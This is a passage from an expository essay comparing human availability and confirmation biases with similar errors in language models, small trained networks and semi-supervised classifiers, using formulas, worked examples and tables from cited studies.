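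The line between beliefs and preferences is not always clear. In a further experiment, the models decided how much to invest after seeing charts of share prices. The larger models' investments depended more on the visually striking parts of the chart, as people's do. Bini and colleagues count this as a preference. But the amount someone invests also depends on the return they expect, so the larger models may have formed their beliefs about returns from whatever stood out, which would be an availability error that grows with model size.

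### Remedies that do not carry over

Bini and colleagues also tried to make the models more rational. Telling them to think of themselves as rational investors raised the share of rational answers by 4.3% on preference questions and 3.3% on belief questions. On three of the preference questions, they added a four-step procedure for calculating the best choice, which brought no improvement. On the same three questions, a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings about human choices, with an instruction to avoid those mistakes, reduced rational answers by about 29% and increased human-like ones by about 20%. The summary may have cued the answers it was meant to prevent.

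Another remedy comes from research showing that people can sometimes improve a judgement by averaging several of their own estimates. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, tried this on GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash at two reasoning settings, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B. Each model gave either one estimate or five weighted ones in a single reply. The study covered five other biases, including anchoring (being drawn towards a number one has just seen), so it provides only indirect evidence about availability and confirmation.

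Jhang chose 45 statistical tests in advance, some of the remedy and some of the biases themselves. Eleven gave a reliable result, but only one of those effects was clearly above the size Jhang had set as meaningful, and it was harmful. Jhang told the models how a short story had turned out and then asked how likely that outcome was, so the right answer was 100%. Having the models give five estimates increased gpt-oss-120b's average shortfall by 10.68 percentage points but reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.19.

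In a follow-up, Jhang compared four kinds of prompt on Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 120B and Spark X2.6. One set of problems required the models to update a probability based on new evidence, and the other presented the same figures as either success rates or failure rates. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

| Prompt | Updating on evidence | Success or failure rates |
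|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 |
| Work through the arithmetic first | 0.76 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 |

Asking for several estimates made the first error worse and almost removed the second, which a single tendency to be biased would not easily explain. Working through the arithmetic nearly eliminated both, but that is only possible when the problem supplies all the numbers. Most situations where someone might overrate a vivid example or defend a favourite theory don't supply them.

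### Errors in the opposite direction

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reports that the average confirmation score was opposite to the human direction in all seven models tested. The availability score was slightly negative in six of the seven, but too small and inconsistent to count as an effect. Only anchoring followed the human direction in every model. Giving the models more room to reason changed none of the biases. The tests used only five questions per bias, so the confirmation result may not hold for other questions.

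Jhang found a similar reversal with hindsight. People who learn how something turned out tend to overstate how likely they would have thought it beforehand. When GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were told an outcome and asked to judge its likelihood as if they didn't know it, they rated it slightly less likely than when they hadn't been told.

These models may be overcorrecting, either because they recognise a test for bias or because they give too much weight to whatever contradicts them, as Gemma 3 12B did with opposing advice. Knipper and colleagues' measure cannot detect overcorrection, because a model that dropped its belief at the first objection, however weak, would get a perfect score for resisting confirmation error.

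## Why do people make these errors?

Psychologists disagree about what causes these errors in people, and whether a machine can share the cause depends on what it is. Their explanations include evolution, how networks of nerve cells learn, how memory works, and what people happen to see and hear.

### Cheap mistakes and costly ones

In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) point out that one of two opposite mistakes is usually more harmful than the other. Someone who mistakes a stick for a snake wastes a little energy, but failing to recognise a real snake may be fatal. Error management theory holds that if such an imbalance lasted for many generations, natural selection should have favoured people who tend to make the less harmful mistake.

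The theory borrows its mathematics from the study of signal detection. If correct judgements cost nothing, a person should act as if there is a snake whenever

p(evidence | snake) / p(evidence | stick) ≥ [p(stick) / p(snake)] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

In Haselton and Nettle's example, sticks are nine times as common as snakes, a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does up to 50. If a miss does 50, the threshold for jumping back is 9 × 1/50, or 0.18, so the person should jump back even if what she sees is five times as typical of a stick as of a snake. Because snakes are also rarer than sticks, the chance of a snake at that threshold is only about 2%.

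A person can take precautions while correctly believing that the chance of harm is 2%, like a doctor who warns of an unlikely drug interaction. If one error does more harm than the other, that can justify cautious behaviour, but justifying a false belief takes a further argument. McKay and Efferson make this distinction in a critique of error management theory, and conclude that biased beliefs can be useful only if people have a limited capacity for forming accurate ones. Haselton and Nettle's model cannot separate false belief from cautious behaviour, because they define adopting a belief as behaving or reasoning as if it were true. Johnson (2013) includes the limited capacity in the theory, describing such biases as the best way to manage errors under cognitive and evolutionary constraints.

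Some experiments do suggest that people hold distorted beliefs. When people saw pictures paired with electric shocks, they overestimated how often shocks had accompanied snakes and spiders. They made no such mistake about flowers, mushrooms or even damaged electrical outlets, which are a more realistic source of shocks. Haselton and Nettle think that general learning is unlikely to produce errors this specific, and that separate mechanisms must have evolved for different dangers.

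The classic availability errors are much less specific. It is hard to think of a danger our ancestors faced that would make people overcount the women in a list because the women are famous, or misjudge whether K is more often the first or third letter of a word. Error management may explain why people overestimate certain threats, but it does not explain why they judge frequency in general by ease of recall.

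Evolution helps explain confirmation errors more than availability errors. Haselton and Nettle argue that a useless ritual does less harm than missing a real chance of control, so selection should favour superstition. For example, a gambler can blow on the dice before every throw with little effort. Her habit resembles running only positive tests, because she never throws without blowing and so never learns that it does nothing. In the experiments Haselton and Nettle cite, the illusion of control disappeared only when people received explicit feedback that their actions had no effect.

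### Reasoning for the sake of argument

Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?*, propose a different evolutionary cause. They think reasoning, by which they mean consciously considering the reasons for a conclusion, evolved mainly to help people argue with each other. Someone who wants to persuade others needs reasons for her own side, and her listeners can look for the flaws. One-sided reasoning would then be a good way for a group to divide the work, and would do harm mainly when people reason alone or with people who already agree with them.

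Their best evidence comes from Wason's four-card selection task. Few people solve it alone, but about 80% do when they discuss it in groups, and transcripts show that most change their minds only after hearing a convincing argument. In another version, the rule stated a stereotype about a group of people. More than half of the group members who disliked the stereotype chose the right cards, compared with fewer than 20% of everyone else. People can evidently look for counterexamples when they want a rule to be false.

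This theory covers only part of what is usually called "confirmation error". Mercier and Sperber agree with Klayman and Ha that positive testing is usually a sound habit, and do not count it as a bias. In *The Argumentative Theory*, Mercier adds that people are biased when they produce arguments but more objective when they evaluate other people's. The theory therefore predicts that people will give one-sided reasons, but not that they will generally misjudge evidence that someone else supplies.

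Dogramaci (2020), in *What is the Function of Reasoning?*, objects that Mercier and Sperber have not adequately defended their premise that winning other people over gives an evolutionary advantage. Michel and Peters (2020), in *Confirmation bias without rhyme or reason*, challenge them more directly. If confirmation bias exists to serve argument, it should be absent from perception and from animals that do not argue, but Michel and Peters present evidence of it in both.

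In one experiment, people looked at two overlapping striped patterns, judged which had the higher contrast and rated their confidence. Raising both contrasts in proportion, for example from 25% and 15% to 50% and 30%, left accuracy unchanged but made people more confident. They seem to have based their confidence on the evidence for their choice and largely ignored the evidence against it. Monkeys did much the same in a task with moving dots, where they could show doubt by taking a small guaranteed reward. So did rats, which showed confidence by waiting longer for a sugar pellet.

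These results are evidence against the claim that the bias occurs only in reasoning. They are less helpful in explaining why people defend their opinions, since an animal can base its confidence on the strongest signal without having any stake in being right. Michel and Peters leave open whether the same mechanism causes both. The simplicity of this shortcut matters for machines because any system that chooses between options could use it.

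Michel and Peters also describe a study in which experimenters secretly reversed some of people's answers to a questionnaire about moral principles. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one reversal, and people tended to justify the views they now thought they had expressed. The reasoning models that Esakkiraja and colleagues studied similarly justified decisions that the researchers had imposed on them. Both the people and the models gave reasons that had not led to the position they were defending.

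### Errors from the way networks learn

If a rat can show a form of the bias, the cause may lie in nerve cells rather than in anything unique to people. *A Neural Network Framework for Cognitive Bias* (Korteling, Brouwer and Toet, 2018) attributes many human errors to a few properties of the brain as a network. Cells that fire together strengthen their connections, and a cell that has just fired is easier to set off again. The brain therefore responds more readily to whatever matches its present state, which the paper proposes as the source of confirmation error. Active cells also inhibit competing cells, so a slightly more active association can quickly suppress the others. Facts that point the other way then never come to mind, which would produce an availability error.

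Korteling and colleagues say that their principles hold for all neural networks, including artificial ones. As evidence they cite a 2017 study in which programs trained on text picked up human stereotypes, but those stereotypes could have come entirely from the text. Some of the mechanisms they describe are specific to living tissue and so don't occur in language models. For example, a cell that has just fired is easier to set off again partly because calcium remains in it.

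Korteling and colleagues object that a rival explanation is circular, because psychologists infer limited mental capacity from people's errors and then use it to explain those errors. Their own explanation risks the same circularity, because the principle that the brain prefers information compatible with what it already holds is close to a restatement of confirmation error. They acknowledge that they could not fit every bias to their principles, particularly biases about gains, losses and statistics. A later report from their institute, the Dutch research organisation TNO (2020), sorts biases into neural and evolutionary groups.

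A trained network provides a better test. *From Conditioning to Category Learning* (Gluck and Bower, 1988) used a very simple network to model how people learn to diagnose imaginary patients from their symptoms. When one disease was much rarer than the other, the model predicted that people would overrate how strongly a symptom points to the rare disease.

Suppose, for example, that 25 of 100 patients have a rare disease and 75 have a common one. Fifteen patients in each group have a rash, so half of the patients with a rash have the rare disease. Fever occurs in 5 of the rare cases and 45 of the common ones. The network has one weight for each symptom and adds up the weights of a patient's symptoms. The target output is +1 for the rare disease and −1 for the common one. After each patient, the network adjusts the weights of that patient's symptoms by a small fraction of its error. If the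 symptoms occur independently within each disease, the weights settle at about +0.35 for a rash and −0.88 for fever. When the only input is a rash, the network therefore favours the rare disease, although the two diseases are equally likely.

The error arises because the network combines the two weights to make its prediction. Twelve patients have both symptoms, nine of them with the common disease, and the weight for fever already accounts for these. The weight for rash mostly reflects the 18 patients who have a rash without fever, 12 of whom have the rare disease. The network's answer is nearly right for those 18 patients. But the network cannot distinguish "fever unknown" from "no fever", so it gives the same answer when nobody has checked for fever. People may confuse the two in the same way.

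*Base-Rate Effects in Category Learning* supports this account. While people were learning from symptom charts, their diagnoses reflected how common each disease was and were close to optimal. They neglected the rarity of the disease, as Gluck and Bower had found, only under some test conditions. The simple network also matched the course of people's learning better than a model that stores every example.

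Neglecting rarity is a wrong judgement of how likely something is, but it is not an availability or confirmation error as defined here. The network has no evolutionary past, was never trained on human text and learns from accurate data, yet its learning rule and its way of representing patients are enough to produce a human-like mistake.

### Drawing on memory

*MINERVA-DM* (Dougherty, Gettys and Ogden, 1999) explains many errors in judging likelihood with a mathematical model of memory. The model stores each experience as a list of features. To judge how common something is, the model compares its description with every stored experience and bases the estimate on the overall similarity.

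We can apply such a model to the lists of famous names. If memory keeps 90% of the features of a famous name and 70% of the features of any other, then in a list of 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, the women contribute 19 × 0.9, or 17.1, and the men 20 × 0.7, or 14. The list seems to contain more women only because their names left clearer traces in memory.

Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2021), in *Memory and Probability*, emphasise what a question brings to mind. A cue calls up similar experiences, which make others harder to recall. This would explain why people overestimate the probability of an unlikely event when a question mentions it but neglect it when nothing reminds them of it.

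People also rarely recall everything relevant before they answer. Suppose someone has heard of 100 house fires, 10 of them deadly, and a deadly fire is four times as easy to recall as a non-deadly one. The chance that the next fire she recalls is deadly is 40/(40 + 90), or 31%, instead of 10%. If she recalls five fires and uses the share of deadly ones as her estimate, it will be at least 20% about 84% of the time. If all the fires were equally easy to recall, it would be that high only 41% of the time.

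Recalling more fires would make her estimate steadier but would not correct it, because it would settle at 31%. She could correct it by counting each deadly fire as a quarter of a case, but only if she knew how much her memory favoured them. This kind of availability error therefore requires both a skewed memory and a failure to allow for the skew.

A skewed memory can even be useful to someone who has little time to think. A bet that wins $5 with a probability of 99% and loses $1,000 with a probability of 1% is a bad one, because it loses about $5 on average. A person who imagines five outcomes at their true frequencies will imagine no losses 95% of the time, and will accept the bet. If losses come to mind half the time instead, and she then scales each imagined outcome back to its true frequency, she will correctly refuse 81% of the time. Statisticians use the same method, called importance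 sampling, to simulate rare disasters. But if she forgets to scale back, losing will seem as likely as winning.

Limited computation could explain confirmation error too. Michel and Peters point out that the world usually changes slowly, so an interpretation that was right a moment ago is probably still right. Tracking every alternative would take up much of the brain's capacity. It may be more efficient to settle on one interpretation and update only that.

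Mercier and Sperber reject limited resources as an explanation because people are good at refuting claims they dislike, even when the task is no easier. This objection is reasonable but not decisive, because someone who wants a rule to be false already has an alternative in mind and may not need to make the effort to think of one. The objection that the explanation is circular is harder to answer in people, because researchers can't set a person's mental capacity. In a machine, they can fix the amount of memory or computation in advance and see whether the error changes.

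### The news as a source of error

A person with a perfect memory would still be misled if the information they received was skewed. News coverage of deaths is the standard example, and researchers often use it as the human baseline for availability errors in language models, so Pachur's reanalysis deserves a closer look.

Pachur looked for studies that had repeated the 1978 work of Lichtenstein and colleagues and included both people's estimates and a measure of media coverage for at least half of the original 41 causes of death. He found two among 816 articles, and had helped write both. The three samples were small, with 74 people in the United States, 45 in Germany and 85 in Switzerland. He used descriptions in the original papers to class 22 of the causes as dramatic and 17 as undramatic.

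He then ranked the causes three times, by actual deaths, by media coverage and by people's estimates, and put each rank on a scale from 0 to 1:

relative rank = (rank − 1) / (number of causes − 1)

A cause of death that ranks 11th from the bottom of 41 by actual deaths scores 0.25. If it ranks 31st from the bottom by media coverage, it scores 0.75 there, so the media distortion is +0.50. Pachur calculated the distortion in people's estimates the same way and compared dramatic with undramatic causes, allowing for how common each cause was.

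Across the three datasets, the media distortion was 0.256 higher for dramatic causes than for undramatic ones, but the difference in people's estimates was only 0.032. Pachur used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit two hypotheses. The original American estimates favoured a difference between dramatic and undramatic causes by about 8 to 1, but the German and Swiss estimates each favoured no difference by almost 5 to 1. All three together favoured no difference by about 7 to 1.

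The evidence favored a link between people's estimates and the cases they recall among their acquaintances by about 120 to 1, but favored no link with media coverage by about 6 to 1. Relying on acquaintances would be sensible, because deaths among them matched the true order of causes somewhat more closely than media coverage did.

Pachur acknowledges that comparing ranks misses some errors. A person who thought tornadoes killed a hundred times as many people as they do would show no distortion if she still ranked them correctly. The analysis also uses group averages, which can conceal what individuals do. It doesn't rule out that news coverage makes people worry more about a risk without changing how common they think it is.

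If a language model overestimated tornado deaths because of news stories, it would be making a mistake that people in the two later studies did not reliably make. The model has no acquaintances to consult, but it might learn from its training data that news reports are a poor guide to how often things happen.

### Prediction instead of psychology

The behavior of language models also suggests a simpler explanation for some human biases. One is the halo effect, in which a good impression of someone in one respect improves people's opinion of them in others. Psychologists usually explain it through the way people form impressions of each other. But a language model can produce the same pattern just by keeping the tone of a text consistent, because a flattering description usually continues with more praise. If the brain also works partly by predicting what comes next, people might show the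 effect for the same reason. The argument extends to confirmation error, since the text that follows a claim usually supports it.

A simpler explanation is not necessarily the right one. People may follow praise with more praise in their writing because they already have the halo effect. If so, prediction explains how a machine copies the bias but not how people came to have it. Prediction could explain the human effect only if there were a pattern that exists independently of it, such as good qualities really tending to occur together. One possible test is to describe an object as attractive and ask people to guess its personality. If the effect depends only on consistent tone, it should appear there too, even though objects have no personality.

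### Predictions for a learner without biology

The explanations lead to different predictions about whether a system that has never learned from people would make these errors, and about what would make its errors larger or smaller.

| Explanation | When such a system should make the errors | What should change them |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal costs | When its training penalises one mistake more than its opposite | Reversing the penalties |
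| Argument | When it gains by persuading others | Judging arguments instead of producing them |
| Network learning | Even when its data are accurate and balanced | A different learning rule or network |
| Memory and limited computation | When it recalls some cases more easily, or can consider only a few | More even recall, or more computation |
| Skewed input | When its data misrepresent how common things are | Correcting the data |
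| Prediction | When its data tend to continue in the same direction | A different training objective |

The pressures that Haselton and Nettle describe do not have to come from evolution. They say that engineers should build systems to favor the less harmful mistake, as a smoke detector does when it goes off over burnt toast. We should therefore expect a machine to make these errors if its training recreates those pressures, even if it does not copy people.

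Next-word prediction does not penalise misses more than false alarms. As in the example of the shark and the cow, the loss is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Pretraining would therefore correct a model that expected the word "snake" too often, however dangerous snakes are.

Reinforcement learning could come closer to the conditions in which human reasoning evolved. If human raters reward a model for answers they find convincing, the model is under some of the pressure that Mercier and Sperber think shaped human reasoning. On their theory, this training should make the model's own arguments more one-sided but not make it worse at judging arguments it didn't write.

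## Do learners that never saw human text make the same errors?

A small neural network trained only on simulated slot machines has no body, no evolutionary past and no exposure to human text. If it still favours evidence that supports its own choices, that tendency requires neither biology nor human text. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024) trained such networks and compared them with language models and people in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*.

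### Learning more from good news

In the first task, a language model made 96 visits to four casinos, each with two slot machines that paid either 50 cents or nothing. In one casino both machines paid out 25% of the time, and in another both paid out 75% of the time. In each of the remaining two, one machine paid out 25% of the time and the other 75%. The prompt listed all the results so far, and the model had to choose which machine to play next.

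Schubert and colleagues described the choices with a standard model of trial-and-error learning. The learner keeps an estimate, V, of what each machine pays. After each play, it compares the reward, r, with its estimate. The difference is the prediction error, and the learner changes its estimate by a share of that error, the learning rate. The version they used has one learning rate for good surprises and another for bad ones:

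V ← V + α⁺ × (r − V), if r is greater than V

V ← V + α⁻ × (r − V), if r is less than V

The learner then tends to play the machine with the higher estimate:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V_A − V_B)))

The larger β is, the more consistently it does so. Schubert and colleagues looked for the values of α⁺, α⁻ and β that best predicted the actual choices.

Claude 1.2, an early Anthropic model, had average learning rates of 0.86 for good surprises and 0.08 for bad ones. In a preprint, Schubert and colleagues had reported almost the same rates for Claude 1.3, 0.87 and 0.10. People in an earlier experiment also learned more from good surprises, but the difference was smaller. Seven other language models, including GPT-4 and four versions of Llama 2, learned more from good surprises too. All of these models are now well out of date.

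Suppose a machine pays 1 or 0 and the learner starts with an estimate of 0.5. At Claude's rates, one win raises the estimate to 0.93, and it then takes eight losses in a row to bring it back below 0.5. If the learner keeps playing a machine that pays with probability p, its estimate settles around the point where the average rise equals the average fall:

V = pα⁺ / (pα⁺ + (1 − p)α⁻)

With equal rates, this is simply p. With Claude's rates, the estimate averages 0.78 for a machine that pays 25% of the time and 0.97 for one that pays 75%, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.50 to 0.19. (The preprint's rates give 0.74 and 0.96, a gap of 0.22.)

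In this formula, each win counts as much as nearly eleven losses, much as each deadly fire counted four times in the house fire example because deadly fires were easier to recall. The asymmetry could therefore produce an availability error as well as a confirmation error. But the estimates are inferred from Claude's choices, not from asking it how often the machines paid, and a player can keep using a machine without believing that it pays 78% of the time.

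### The machine not played

The second task tested whether Claude favoured good news in general or only news that supported its choice. In half of the casinos, the prompt also reported what the other machine would have paid. A player who favours good news in general should learn more from wins than from losses on both machines. Claude learned more from wins on the machine it had played and more from losses on the other, so it gave more weight to results that supported its choice. A model with two learning rates, one for results that supported the choice and one for results that counted against it, described Claude's behaviour better than a model with four.

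In the third task, some of the results in the prompt came from someone else's plays, which the experimenters had divided equally between the two machines. For its own plays, Claude's learning rates were 0.36 for wins and 0.08 for losses. For the other person's plays, a single rate was enough, which suggests that Claude learned equally from wins and losses. Similarly, showing Gemma 3 12B its earlier answer made it overconfident only if the prompt did not attribute that answer to another model.

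People show all three patterns in matching experiments. A language model could have learned them from human writing, so Schubert and colleagues needed a learner that had not been trained on any.

### Networks that have only played slot machines

The researchers trained small transformers, the general type of network that language models use. At each step, the network received its last choice, the reward and a few numbers describing the situation, such as which casino it was in. For every training game, the researchers drew new payout probabilities, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. After each game, they adjusted the network's weights to increase its reward in future games.

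The machines change with every game, so a network trained this way cannot memorise which one is best and has to learn how to learn from results within a game. After 5,000 rounds of training, the researchers froze the weights and gave the networks the same three tasks as Claude. The networks could then learn only from the results they had seen so far, as a language model learns from its prompt.

The networks earned more than both Claude and the human players, and they showed the same three patterns. They learned more from wins than from losses on the machine they had played, more from losses on the other machine, and equally from both when the choice had been forced. In the second task the contrast was even stronger than Claude's. The paper gives the networks' learning rates only as a chart, but the data from the first task clearly favoured unequal rates, with an average probability of 0.97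 for the model with two rates and 0.03 for the model with one.

Schubert and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry may be a rational response to such tasks rather than a bias. On this view, people and machines behave alike because they face the same problem. The experiment shows that neither human text nor an evolved brain is needed to produce the pattern. It provides less evidence about architecture, because the networks were transformers too.

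It also leaves open where Claude's asymmetry came from. The small networks were trained to win at slot machines, whereas pretraining teaches a language model to predict text. If the asymmetry helps with winning, that explains why the small networks developed it, but Claude would have had to acquire it another way, such as by imitating people or through later reinforcement learning.

### When the asymmetry helps

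Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2024), in *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, studied the same question without a neural network. Each simulated player consisted of only five numbers. Two were the learning rates for good and bad surprises, one was β, and two controlled a tendency to repeat or avoid recent choices regardless of their results.

In each generation, 1,000 players made 160 choices between two options. The simulation then removed the 50 least accurate players and duplicated the 50 most accurate. After 200 generations, the surviving players had the settings that worked best. Hoxha and colleagues ran this process 100 times for each environment. Natural selection inspired the method, but the simulation uses it only to search for good settings and includes nothing specific to human evolution.

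| Environment | Runs that favoured learning more from good surprises | Runs that favoured repeating choices |
|---|---|---|
| Options pay 5% and 95% | 100% | 84% |
| Options pay 25% and 75% | 100% | 52% |
| Options pay 45% and 55% | 100% | 0% |
| Options pay 5% and 55% | 100% | 52% |
| Options pay 45% and 95% | 36% | 80% |
| Options swap once | 100% | 0% |
| Options swap 7 times | 96% | 0% |
| Options swap 31 times | 0% | 0% |

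Learning more from good surprises than from bad ones was usually the better strategy when the odds stayed the same, but not when rewards were common or the options swapped every few choices. A player whose best option may turn bad at any moment has to notice losses quickly. *Confirmatory reinforcement learning changes with age during adolescence* (2022) makes the same distinction, citing earlier simulations in which the benefit was largest when the odds were stable.

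The formula for the long-run estimate explains part of this. Suppose a learner gives each win three times the weight of a loss. For machines that pay 10% and 40% of the time, its estimates average 0.25 and 0.67, so the gap grows from 0.30 to 0.42 and the better machine is easier to identify. For machines that pay 60% and 90% of the time, the estimates average 0.82 and 0.96, so the gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.15, and it would be better to give losses more weight. In both cases, it helps to give the rarer result more weight.

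That explanation cannot apply in the 25% and 75% environment, where the gap is widest when the two rates are equal. Hoxha and colleagues suggest that the asymmetry also cancels noise. A player who has found the better option will still lose a quarter of the time, and reacting strongly to each loss would drive the player back to the worse one.

However, too much asymmetry can trap a learner on the wrong machine. If a win counts more than three times as much as a loss, the average estimate for a machine that pays 25% of the time rises above 0.5, which is higher than the starting estimate for an untried machine. At Claude's rates in the first task, that average estimate would be 0.78, so a learner that began with the poor machine could stay with it for a long time. In Hoxha and colleagues' 25% and 75% environment, the two learning rates differed by only 0.21 on average, compared with 0.78 for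 Claude.

If the fitted rates are accurate, a moderate asymmetry may therefore be a good strategy, while Claude's was excessive. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* (2024) extends the simulations from single learners to groups, where moderation also matters.

Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only tasks in which the asymmetry helps. If the task is the cause, networks trained on machines that nearly always pay, or that swap every few plays, should learn more from losses. If they still learned more from wins, the network or the training method would be a better explanation.

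### A habit of repeating choices

The learning rates may actually be equal. Someone who plays the same machine again after a loss may have given the loss little weight, or may tend to repeat choices. A model with no term for repetition can describe this behaviour only by lowering the learning rate for losses.

Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, demonstrated the problem with simulated players. The players learned equally from good and bad surprises, with both learning rates at 0.5, but tended to repeat recent choices. Fitting the usual model with two learning rates wrongly indicated that they learned more from good surprises. When the players also saw the result of the option they had not chosen, the fit wrongly showed the full confirmation pattern.

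The solution is to fit both explanations at once. Sugawara and Katahira added a record of recent choices, C, for each option. C rises towards 1 when the player chooses the option and falls towards 0 when the player chooses the other one. The probability of choosing A then depends on both differences:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V_A − V_B) − φ(C_A − C_B)))

A positive φ means the player tends to repeat choices regardless of results. In simulations, this combined model correctly distinguished the habit from unequal learning rates.

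In much of the human data, the asymmetry weakened or disappeared once the model allowed for repetition. It disappeared among 143 people in an online experiment, where the usual model had shown a clear asymmetry. Sugawara and Katahira also reanalysed the data from *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (2017). The asymmetry disappeared among 20 people who saw only the result of their own choice, and became much weaker among another 20 who saw both results. In a third dataset, with 16 people, the learning rates remained unequal, but those people had learned more from bad surprises than from good ones.

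Repetition is probably only part of the explanation in people. Hoxha and colleagues cite a later analysis of nine datasets that found both unequal learning rates and a habit of repetition. But the human result is much less certain than it appears from the comparison with Claude.

Schubert and colleagues did not fit a repetition term to Claude or to their trained networks, so they cannot exclude this explanation for either. They acknowledge that another process might produce the pattern. They also write that experiments with people had not yet supported the alternatives, although Sugawara and Katahira had published such support three years earlier.

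A repetition habit could explain the third task as well. If Claude tended to repeat its own choices, fitting the model would give unequal rates for Claude's plays. The rates for the other person's plays would be equal, because those plays were split evenly between the machines and had no connection with what Claude would choose next. All three of Schubert and colleagues' findings could therefore come from a player that weighs every outcome fairly but is reluctant to switch.

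There is a further reason to doubt that the trained networks hold asymmetric beliefs. Schubert and colleagues describe them as close to the best possible learners, in the sense of Bayes' rule. When every payout probability is equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives the following estimate after w wins in n plays:

V = (w + 1) / (n + 2)

The next result changes this estimate by 1/(n + 3) of the prediction error, whether it is a win or a loss. The learning rate is one third for the first play and falls to 1/23 after 20 plays. A network that followed Bayes' rule would therefore have no asymmetry in its beliefs, but it would still look stubborn late in a game, when a single loss barely changes the estimate. Schubert and colleagues fitted a model whose learning rates stay constant throughout the game, so the fit might turn this justified stubbornness into a low learning rate for losses.

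Hoxha and colleagues' players could not slow their learning in this way because their learning rates were fixed and they stored only one estimate of each option's value, with no count of how often they had tried it. For a learner with these limits, unequal learning rates can be a useful substitute for tracking how much evidence it has. The asymmetry would then result from both the task and the limit on memory.

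The fitted rates also depend on what the learner expects before its first play. Ni, Sun and Li (2023) found in *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry* that if a learner starts out more pessimistic than the fitted model assumes, the model overestimates its learning rate for good surprises and underestimates the one for bad surprises. When they estimated each person's starting expectation instead of fixing it, they found that people learned more from bad surprises. Schubert and colleagues fixed the starting value at the average reward. This is reasonable for their trained networks, which had played thousands of games with that average, but nobody knows what Claude expected before its first play.

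### Newer models that rarely switch

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 on a similar game, in which the models chose between two planets that might yield gold. Each model played 200 games of 100 rounds in each condition. When both planets yielded gold 25% of the time and the models were set to give their least random output, they chose the same planet in at least 80% of the rounds in 90% to 97% of the games. After a round without gold, they switched only 3% to 9% of the time.

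This did not reduce their rewards, because both planets gave the same reward. But discovering that required trying both planets, and the models settled on one after little or no comparison. They almost always began with Planet X, which was named first. Schubert and colleagues had avoided this problem by shuffling the order of the machines and excluding letters that Claude strongly favored or disfavored, including X and Y.

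Wang and colleagues explain the same kind of stubbornness differently. They fitted a single learning rate for outcomes that were better or worse than expected, and it was low, between 0.09 and 0.22 in the games with equal planets. The models also chose the planet with the higher estimate almost every time, so a small early advantage was enough to settle the choice. They leave the repetition term to future work. The stubbornness of language models in these games is well supported, but unequal learning rates, slow learning with consistent choices, or a tendency to repeat choices could each explain it.

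Whether this behaviour counts as a confirmation error depends on how broadly the term is used. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* acknowledges that the term strictly means reinforcing one's initial beliefs, but extends it to learning more from results that favour one's current choice, even without an earlier belief about it. If the learning rates really are unequal, this is a form of the weighing error, and the trained networks share it with people playing the same game. If the cause is a habit of repeating choices, no evidence has been weighed unfairly, and the behaviour has only the name in common with that error. Either way, the result offers little evidence about Wason's students, who had an explicit rule in mind and had to decide how to test it.

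### A classifier that learns from its own guesses

Engineers also use the term "confirmation bias" for a fault that has nothing to do with human text. Because labelling images by hand is expensive, they often train a classifier on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. In pseudo-labelling, the network first learns from the labelled images and then guesses the labels of the rest. It trains on those guesses as if they were correct, makes new guesses and repeats the process. If it mistakes a dog for a cat, the next round of training teaches it that the dog is a cat.

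*Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) used a version in which each pseudo-label is a set of probabilities. Training on such a label would not by itself make the network more certain. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 60% and the pseudo-label does too, the loss is already as small as possible. But the method also penalises undecided predictions, to stop the network from spreading probability across several labels on every image.

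The effect is easy to calculate for a single image with two possible classes. For a pseudo-label that gives "cat" the probability q, the network's new probability, p, is the one that minimises

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p) + 0.4 × H(p)

Here H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%, and 0.4 is the weight that Arazo and colleagues gave to the penalty. If q starts at 60%, p becomes 66%. That becomes the next pseudo-label, and the following rounds give 74%, 83% and 91%. The predicted probability that the image shows a cat keeps rising, although the network receives no new information about the image. In real training, other images also affect the result and can correct the mistake if enough of their labels are right.

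Arazo and colleagues measured the damage on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. The table shows the share of images that the network misclassified.

| Training method | 500 labelled images | 4,000 labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pseudo-labelling | 52.44% | 11.40% |
| At least 16 labelled images in every batch of 100 | 35.08% | 10.90% |
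| Blended images | 32.10% | 7.16% |
| Both remedies | 13.68% | 6.90% |

With only 500 labels, a batch of 100 training images contains about one true label, so the network learns mostly from its own guesses. It grew more certain of its wrong answers during training, and two remedies each reduced that certainty. One was to show the network the labelled images more often. The other was to blend two images and their labels, for example 70% of a cat with 30% of a truck, which discourages overconfident predictions.

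Learning from its own guesses can also help a network. Simple pseudo-labelling clearly improved on the 19.26% error of a network trained on only the 4,000 labelled images. With 500 labels, simple pseudo-labelling did worse than ignoring the other images, which gave an error of 43.64%. These comparisons are approximate, because the networks without pseudo-labels used some additional training techniques and a different set of test images. Still, they suggest that the method amplifies the network's initial accuracy or error, so it helps when most of the first guesses are right and does harm when many are wrong.

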